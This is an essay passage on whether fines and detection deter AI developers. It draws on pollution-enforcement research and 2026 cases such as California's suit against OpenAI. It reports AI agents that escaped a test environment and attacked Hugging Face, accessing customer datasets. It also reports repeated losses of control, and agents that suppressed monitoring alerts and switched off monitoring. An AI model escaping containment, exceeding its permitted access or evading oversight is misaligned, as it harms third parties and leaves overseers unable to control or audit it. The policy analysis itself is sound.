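*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this system achieves. A working-paper version describes a Texas oil refinery that got the label in 2011 after someone caused a leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open. When the refinery had another small release the next year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it lost the label in 2013.

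The working paper covers 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013 and shows how steeply enforcement rises:

| Status of the plant | Quarters with an inspection | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8% | $40 |
| Ordinary violator | 23% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 40% | $8,050 |

Blundell and colleagues modelled a plant in violation as deciding each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. They used differences in how steeply enforcement escalates across regions and industries to infer how costly plants found fines, inspections and the label itself. They estimated that a typical plant would pay $480,000 in fines to avoid an investment, and $10,900 to avoid a quarter with the label.

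In simulations, damage from pollution would rise by 164% if every violator faced the same fine and the total collected stayed the same, according to the published version. Without escalation, keeping pollution at its current level would require total fines about six times as high. Escalation keeps total fines lower because most plants fix their problems while fines are still low, and only the most reluctant ever face the high ones.

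The 164% estimate depends heavily on the model. In the working paper, a simpler version that assumed every plant had the same costs produced an increase of only about 21%, which still supports escalation.

Blundell and colleagues also simulated doubling the fines for high priority violators. The share of plants classified as high priority violators fell from 1.3% to 1.0%, and pollution damage fell by less than 3%. In the model, plants can respond only through large investments, so the results may leave out smaller improvements such as better maintenance.

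An actual increase in fines seems to have had a much larger effect. In 2012 the EPA reviewed Florida's environmental agency and found its penalties for high priority violations inadequate. The agency then raised them substantially but treated plants without such violations much as before. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell 2019) compared Florida plants before and after the review with plants in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina. Emissions from Florida plants fell by about 31% relative to those in the other states, and compliance improved most at plants with the highest expected compliance costs.

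In the Florida study, plants without the priority label also complied more, even though enforcement against them had barely changed, presumably because a future violation could now lead to a much larger penalty. This is some of the best evidence that larger fines deter companies that have not yet had to pay them. But a federal rebuke may have convinced plants that Florida's agency would be stricter in general, so the size of the fines may not explain all of the 31%.

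Closer attention from regulators can also improve compliance. The EPA kept a monthly watch list of priority violators, originally for internal use. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, found that a plant's chance of being in violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after the EPA first listed it.

### Random workplace inspections

California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random, which largely removes the bias that arises when inspectors target particular workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that had a random inspection with 409 similar ones that did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 2% to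 18% for injury rates and 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales or jobs.

The comparison was not quite a true experiment. Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the random draw but were not selected, so they chose the comparison group themselves, matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate" in a review with the same title, though it noted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

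The study measured injuries, so it shows that enforcement can reduce harm as well as violations. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from fear of a fine, because inspectors may also point out hazards that employers had overlooked and are willing to fix. AI developers might benefit from such help less often, because they usually know more about their models than any inspector does.

### Whether size or certainty matters more

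For a company that cares only about the expected penalty, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker's theory predicts that doubling the size will deter managers more if they are risk-averse, and that doubling the chance will deter them more if they are risk-seeking.

The evidence varies with the method. In laboratory experiments, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2012) found that raising the size of a penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in its probability. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart 2012) found that regulated facilities were equally sensitive to the size and probability of penalties.

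*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) provides the most direct field evidence, using data on wastewater from American chemical plants. Where penalties were already large and likely, making them larger or more likely reduced pollution, and likelihood had the greater effect. The same changes increased pollution where penalties were small and unlikely.

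That second finding resembles the day-care experiment, in which a small fine led parents to arrive later. The subtitle of a 2014 version by Earnhart and Friesen refers to the "crowding out of intrinsic motivation", meaning that a penalty can weaken people's own reasons for doing the right thing. A small penalty may do this without being large enough to replace those reasons. If developers react in the same way, low and rare state fines could do some harm. But the paper mills responded strongly to small and infrequent fines, so this possibility is worth watching for but is hardly a reason to repeal the laws.

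Field studies deserve more weight than laboratory experiments, because companies make decisions differently from individuals in an experiment. The field studies suggest that the certainty of being fined affects compliance somewhat more than the size of the fine, at least once fines are large enough for companies to notice.

However, the chance of being fined cannot exceed 100%, so the expected fine cannot exceed the legal maximum. California would have to raise its cap before better detection could do much to deter a profitable early release. The European cap is high enough that a greater chance of being fined could change a developer's decision without any change in the law.

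### A review of the wider evidence

The studies above could be favourable exceptions. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched for all quantitative research on legal measures against corporate crime, from price-fixing to pollution, and summarised 106 of the 265 eligible studies. They sorted the measures into new laws, punitive sanctions such as fines and arrests, non-punitive actions such as warning letters, regulatory policies such as inspections, other sanctions, and combinations of these.

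The table gives their averages for studies that correlated each type of measure with companies' offending at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Estimates averaged | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions alone | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policies alone | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several types combined | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

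Only the combined measures had a statistically significant effect. *What Works?*, a 2016 update by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, used 80 estimates from 58 studies and again found that only combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend a mixture of measures, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

These results only weakly support the recommendation. The average effects of punishment alone and of combined measures differ by 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An effect of 0.11 is also small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in offending.

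Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence. In the few cases where they could compare the two, effects were smaller in experiments than in other studies. Some of the published evidence for deterrence may therefore reflect poor methods.

The review counts both a fine for water pollution and an arrest for price-fixing as punitive sanctions, and averaging such different studies can hide a strong effect in one setting behind a weak one in another. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018), by several of the same researchers, argues that pooling results is problematic in a field whose central concept is this unclear. The review is a good reason to doubt that fines deter companies in general, but it does not overturn the results for paper mills or for Florida.

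### How far the results carry over to AI

Like the paper mills, frontier developers deal with the same regulators repeatedly and will hear about any fine on a competitor. They are also unsure how strict those regulators will be. The first few fines under the AI laws could therefore affect the whole industry, and an attorney general might deter more by bringing one solid case early than by waiting for a perfect one. But the effect on the mills had faded considerably by the second year, so one case every five years would probably not be enough to sustain deterrence.

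The mills also had much less to gain from a violation than a frontier AI developer could have. They could save some money on wastewater treatment or produce a little more paper, and fines averaging $48,000 were evidently enough to influence them. The responses that Shimshack and Ward measured are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond if its gain were many times the maximum fine.

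Pollution permits set numerical limits, and a mill can measure whether it is meeting them. When one mill is fined, managers at nearby mills know what to do to avoid a fine. There is no comparable measure of whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and experts disagree about the standard. If a regulator fined one developer for breaking a promise in its safety framework, others might keep their promises or make vaguer ones. The pollution results therefore apply best to duties with a clear test, such as reporting an incident on time.

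Escalating fines suit violations that recur and do limited damage each time. They save money partly by penalizing first violations lightly, which is sensible for a small leak. New York and Illinois also set a lower maximum fine for a first violation, but a developer's first reckless release could cause a catastrophe. A better design might keep the lower maximum for late reports and remove it for broken safety commitments that put lives at risk.

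The possibility of a catastrophe also means that a large drop in violations may not be enough. Suppose developers would make nine reckless releases over some period, each with a 1% chance of disaster, and fines prevent six of them, which matches the two-thirds reduction at the paper mills. The overall risk of disaster would fall from 8.6% to 3.0%. For most pollutants, a two-thirds cut in violations would be a great success, but a 3% chance of a catastrophe is still very high. The three remaining releases might also be the most dangerous, if developers stand to gain most from their most capable models.

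Researchers will struggle to measure the effect of AI fines directly. Suppose five developers each make ten releases a year and break the law on five of the 50. If a fine halved the rate of violations, there would be two or three the next year. Even if the fine had done nothing, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing two or fewer. Telling the difference would take several years of data, and by then the models, the standards and the developers would probably have changed.

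## Would a violation be detected and proved?

American paper mills had to report their discharges every month, so a regulator that wanted to fine one already had the evidence. Frontier developers keep most of the evidence about their safeguards to themselves. A developer pays a fine only if someone outside the company learns of the violation, an enforcer then brings a case, and the case succeeds. The chance of paying is therefore

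p = d × c × w

where d is the chance that outsiders find out, c is the chance that an enforcer then acts, and w is the chance that it wins and collects. If these are 60%, 50% and 50%, p is 15%. Because they multiply, one very low number keeps p low however high the others are.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s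 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the views of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

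The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Nine months later it sued OpenAI, mainly over a different matter.

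In this case d was close to one because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report, so a small nonprofit could compare them within days. That is a success for a transparency law. Winning in court would be much harder. If a judge accepted the Midas Project's reading, the state would have to show only that the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure.

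It is hard to predict which reading a court would choose. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. But when a law imposes a penalty, they often resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Either approach could apply to a safety framework, because the developer writes it and the state punishes breaches of it.

SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would only partly protect OpenAI. If OpenAI sincerely misread its framework, the exemption could defeat a charge that it misled the public about its compliance. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, which the exemption does not mention.

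### What an ambiguous promise is worth

Since the law holds developers to what they write, they may benefit even more from ambiguous promises than from modest ones. Customers and journalists can recognize a modest promise as weak and compare it with a rival's, but an ambiguous promise can sound strict and still be very hard to enforce.

Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by releasing a model early and faces a maximum fine of $300 million, as the company with $10 billion in turnover would in Europe. If the developer's framework is clear and p is 15%, the expected penalty is $45 million, so the developer waits. If ambiguous wording cuts its chance of losing in court from 50% to 10%, p falls to 3% and the expected penalty to $9 million. The developer then releases the model, even though the maximum fine and the chance that outsiders discover the violation are unchanged.

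A developer can make its framework only so vague, because its own engineers need to know which tests to run. Regulators can also press for more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Legislators could also tell courts to read an unclear commitment against the developer that wrote it. The developer would then gain nothing in court from ambiguity, though it could still promise less.

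### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

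According to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to Altman in August, Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the FBI, and OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

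The public therefore learned of the incident because the agents attacked a company that could catch them. A victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI would have decided whether to tell anyone outside the company. Outsiders have even less to find when a developer skips a safeguard and no incident follows.

The delay also complicates deterrence theory, which assumes that managers know what they are risking. They cannot weigh a fine against conduct that nobody has noticed. A possible fine can still persuade a company to pay for better monitoring, provided that ignorance is no defence. If the law punished only violations that managers knew about, a developer could reduce its expected penalty by looking less carefully for violations.

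California's frontier law did not require a report of the incident. The state said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" suggests why. A developer must report an incident if:

- it loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
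- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and death or injury follows;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a loss of control over hundreds of agents doesn't count unless it injures someone or involves deception that points to a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

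A high threshold is useful because a small state office could receive thousands of reports, and miss the few that mattered, if developers had to report every unauthorised action by an agent. But the present definition leaves out near misses, which can warn a regulator of a problem before it causes serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California could require confidential reports of any loss of control that reaches another organisation's computers, and fine developers only for failing to report.

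### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in September. His office then subpoenaed OpenAI and said it was monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco.

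The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under this claim, the state alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them without adequate monitoring, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. Public nuisance doctrine lets a government stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The alleged nuisance is the danger that OpenAI's tests pose to any computer connected to the internet.

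According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The public did not know about the rest until the state investigated, and OpenAI may have had no duty to disclose any of them because of SB 53's reporting threshold. The true number could also be higher, since OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim and may have missed other incidents.

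The subpoena did not get the state everything it wanted. According to passages quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI supplied "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Filing suit should improve the state's position, because a judge can now order OpenAI to hand over documents and punish it if it refuses.

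OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has worked constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company also points to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has since strengthened (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

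If other labs have had similar incidents, OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, and c, the chance of a case once something has gone wrong, is probably low for each incident. Enforcers may have chosen OpenAI because its agents' attack was the most public. A developer could conclude that it should avoid spectacular failures, which are not always the dangerous ones.

### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53

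The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's section on public nuisance. It does not cite the state's frontier AI law, even though the alleged conduct seems close to what that law forbids. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the complaint also alleges that the company lacked the continuous, robust monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

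The state could still use a breach of SB 53's framework duty to support its case, because a plaintiff can show that a business practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that it broke another statute. But the state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, not the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

The older law has practical advantages for a prosecutor. It lets a judge order a company to change its practices, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. The state also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone, only that its statements were likely to. And judges have applied the law for decades, so its meaning is more settled than that of a statute less than a year old.

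The nuisance claim is less certain. California's best-known success with this doctrine was against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. Local governments began that case in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, a state judge rejected a similar claim by several counties and the city of Oakland against makers of opioid painkillers. Given this history, a developer might expect even a strong case to take years, and might put w well below one.

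If general laws can apply to unsafe testing, the low penalty caps in the frontier statutes matter less. A developer that fully complies with SB 53 could still face a large claim for deception. But such a claim requires a misleading statement or an unfair practice, so a developer that admitted its safeguards were poor would be harder to sue.

### How many violations?

The maximum fine depends on what counts as one violation. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so the maximum is $5,000 per violation if both are liable for every violation. The table shows the maximum fine under several possible ways of counting. The figure for attackers' actions comes from Headwaters Wire, and the number of misled customers is invented for illustration.

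| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI did not disclose | 53 | $265,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer who relied on a misleading safety statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

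The highest total is nearly 19,000 times the lowest, although the facts are the same in every row. California courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of individual communications as violations.

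Deception could therefore bring the largest penalties in the case, because a company can make the same misleading statement to many people. Failing to monitor experiments looks more like a single act, or at most one act per experiment. If SB 53 applied and a court found 80 separate breaches of the framework, the maximum penalty would be $80 million. That is 200 times what the Unfair Competition Law allows for 80 violations, but far less than it allows for a million misled customers.

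A developer deciding whether to skip a safeguard can't know which method a court will use to calculate the penalty. It may plan for the highest total if it is cautious, or the lowest if it is optimistic. Judges can also set penalties below the maximum, and usually do when the multiplication produces an absurd result.

The state also wants restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. These could exceed the penalties, but they are hard to calculate because the attack came out of internal tests, which earn OpenAI nothing directly. Court orders may matter more to the company than the money. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its business practices. Such an order could slow the development of every later model.

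### Other enforcers

OpenAI faces scrutiny from more than one attorney general. The 15 who wrote to Altman in August told the company to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any internal complaints about safeguards, and to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it can run them responsibly. Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). None of the 15 states has a frontier AI law like California's, so their attorneys general would have to rely on general statutes.

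Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds and then thousands of incidents in which their models had acted without human control. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties. They can ask a judge to order changes, as these four have done.

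If five enforcers each had an independent 10% chance of winning a case over the same violation, the chance that at least one of them won would be 41%. In practice, their chances rise and fall together because they depend on the same evidence. If OpenAI's documents prove a violation, several enforcers may win, but if the enforcers never obtain those documents, all five may lose. Additional enforcers therefore raise c, the chance that somebody acts, more than they raise the chance of finding proof.

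### Europe's first requests for information

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. According to Mills's report, the office sent requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September, which may be the same round or a later one.

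The office asked the providers of the most powerful models extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. It has also set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler found the office's approach very cooperative before August but thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

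These powers fill some of the gaps in the American laws. The Commission can ask what a developer did without waiting for an incident or a leak. Its case also depends less on the wording of a framework, because Article 55 imposes the duty to reduce risk directly. The AI Office would still have to show that a developer did too little, and experts disagree about how much is enough.

After requesting information, the Commission must still send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before it can impose a fine, which the company can then challenge in the EU's courts. In early December, more than three months after the first requests, Mätzler was still drawing lessons from them.

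### What could raise the chance of being caught

Illinois will require large developers to commission a yearly independent audit from 2028. Auditors can see test records that no outsider sees now, so audits should raise d for violations that leave no victim. If audits raised d from 60% to 90% in the earlier example, p would rise from 15% to 22.5% for a developer with a clear framework, but only from 3% to 4.5% for one with an ambiguous framework. The second increase is smaller because an auditor has as much trouble as a judge in deciding whether a developer kept an unclear promise.

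Whether an audit reveals a violation depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. These auditors often falsely reported that plants met the pollution limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports became far less common, and the plants cut their pollution. An Illinois developer will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment.

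A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. If a developer skips a promised test in February and the auditor arrives the next January, the model may have been on sale for 11 months. The audit can still lead to a fine, so it can deter the developer in advance, but it can't stop the release.

Employees find out about violations much sooner than outsiders. SB 53 protects staff who work on severe risks if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. The 15 attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct.

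Protection from retaliation may not be enough to persuade an employee who owns valuable shares in the company to report a violation. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of a $300 million fine would be $30 million to $90 million, but for a $1 million fine it would be only $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for a ruined career at a leading AI company. Low caps on fines therefore make violations harder to detect, because they leave too little money for a worthwhile reward.

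Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and can examine its models and practices as it develops them. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in the autumn of 2026, with partners that include the nonprofit METR. An embedded evaluator could notice a skipped test before the release. But the developer can require some redactions, and a company that planned to break its commitments could choose not to invite evaluators. Evaluators also have no general duty to tell an attorney general what they find, and companies might show them less if they had one.

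Regulators also need people who can understand what they receive. The first page of California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. They produced a substantial case within about two months of the investigation's announcement, which suggests that a small team can act quickly when a victim has already documented an attack. When there has been no incident, deciding whether a safeguard was adequate takes engineers who can run their own tests. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The state would have to compete with the developers it regulates to hire these engineers.

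### What could lower it

Some evidence of a violation may never exist. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to California's complaint as reported by the Associated Press. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the monitoring fails, the company has no record of what happened, so investigators cannot get one through a subpoena or an audit.

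Congress could also stop states from enforcing their AI laws, and the Senate draft described earlier would override those laws altogether. If developers see a one in three chance that such a law will pass and end any pending state case, a 15% chance of having to pay falls to 10% even before Congress votes. The threat also makes attorneys general less willing to spend two years on a case that a new statute might end.

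A federal law would not necessarily reduce p overall. If it gave a well-staffed agency the power to inspect developers, as some of the bills would, the chance of detection could be much higher than any state could achieve alone. The effect on p depends on whether Congress replaces the state laws it removes.

The effect of such a law on cases like California's would depend heavily on its wording. A statute that displaced only state rules on frontier models would leave consumer-protection and nuisance claims intact, but one that barred states from regulating AI development in any form might end them. Political support for the broader version may be weak, since all 15 attorneys general who threatened OpenAI in August are Republicans and would lose some of their powers.

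In Europe the pressure comes from trade policy. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the American government denied a visa to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with that law. Most leading frontier developers are American, so a large AI Act fine would probably provoke a similar response.

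The Commission went ahead with both fines, so developers can't count on trade threats to protect them. Pressure may still affect the size and timing of a fine, and outsiders can't easily judge either. The Commission fined X two years after opening formal proceedings. If an AI Act case took as long, a developer could release several generations of models between the violation and the penalty.

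## What has changed AI companies' deployment decisions so far

Neither California nor the European Commission has announced a fine under its frontier AI rules, so nobody can yet observe how a developer responds to one. But regulators and courts have pressed AI companies for several years under older laws on privacy, online safety and copyright. The table lists the main cases by date.

| Case | What the company faced | What changed | How soon |
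|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI's face database, France, 2022 | €20 million fine and an order to stop | Nothing the regulator could verify | Not within six months |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Order to stop processing Italians' data | OpenAI withdrew the service, then added a privacy notice, opt-outs and an age question | Withdrawal within two days, changes within a month |
| Meta's training on European posts, 2024 | Pressure from the Irish regulator | Meta paused for nearly a year, then resumed with more protections | Before the training began |
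| Grok's training on European posts, 2024 | Urgent court application in Ireland | X agreed to stop permanently | About a month |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Order to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek lost the Italian market but did not meet the regulator's demands | No compliance by March 2026 |
| Anthropic's pirated books, 2025 | Lawsuit, settled for $1.5 billion | Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files | 13 months after the suit |
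| Grok's image tool, 2026 | National blocks, investigations and possible fines | X restricted the editing of photos of real people | Nine days after the British regulator's first contact |
| X's blue checkmarks, 2026 | €120 million fine | The Commission accepted X's plan to correct its violations | Seven months after the fine |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Public criticism and the prospect of legal action | OpenAI asked for a stricter law and began rewriting its safety rules | About a month |

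Timing alone does not show that pressure caused a change. Most of these companies faced regulators, angry users and bad press at once, and some might have changed their products anyway. The list also misses the cases in which deterrence works best. If a developer quietly postponed a launch after its lawyers estimated the possible fine, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

### Italy's order and Italy's fine

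On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Sam Altman replied that the company would "of course defer" and immediately stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

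On 12 April 2023, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, set its conditions for ChatGPT's return (*ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask Italian users to declare their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI made changes to meet the regulator's concerns, DW and others reported.

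OpenAI had a reason to hurry because it could not serve Italian users until it satisfied the Garante. The regulator had less leverage once the service was back. One remaining condition required OpenAI to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that OpenAI ran a campaign without agreeing its terms with the Garante, which thought it far too short to reach the public. OpenAI called the dispute a misunderstanding. It did cooperate on another later condition, hiring a company called Yoti to check users' ages.

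The €15 million fine came in November 2024, 19 months after the order, so it could not have caused the changes OpenAI made in 2023. The Garante counted those changes in OpenAI's favour when it set the amount. According to Chiara, the fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, or about six days' revenue.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and the court held that the Italian case should then have moved to Ireland. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. This defence would not help a developer under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because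 the Commission enforces those rules itself.

The order clearly achieved more than the fine, but their effects are hard to separate. European privacy law lets a regulator fine a company up to 4% of its turnover for defying such an order, so OpenAI also had to consider a possible fine in 2023. The changes were also cheap, since a privacy notice and an opt-out form cost far less than holding back a new model for months. ChatGPT's false statements about real people were much harder to fix. The Garante found that this violation was continuing in February 2024 and passed that part of the case to Ireland. As of March 2026, no other European privacy regulator had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

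### Pauses without a fine

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained longer pauses without fining anyone. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to postpone training its AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta went ahead in May 2025, after it gave users clearer notice, made it easier to object, and added technical protections such as removing identifying details from the data. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

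Meta's pause is encouraging for safety regulators because the company accepted a delay of nearly a year while its rivals kept going. But Meta gave up only one source of data and continued to release models trained on others. Holding back its best model for a year at a regulator's request would be a much larger concession.

An order can also fail to change the product. In January 2025 the Garante issued the same kind of order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek as it had against OpenAI. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that DeepSeek failed to engage with the privacy rules and that the ban was still in force more than a year later. A ban in one country gives a company a reason to improve only if the company wants to return to that market.

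### Grok's image tool

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress that person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

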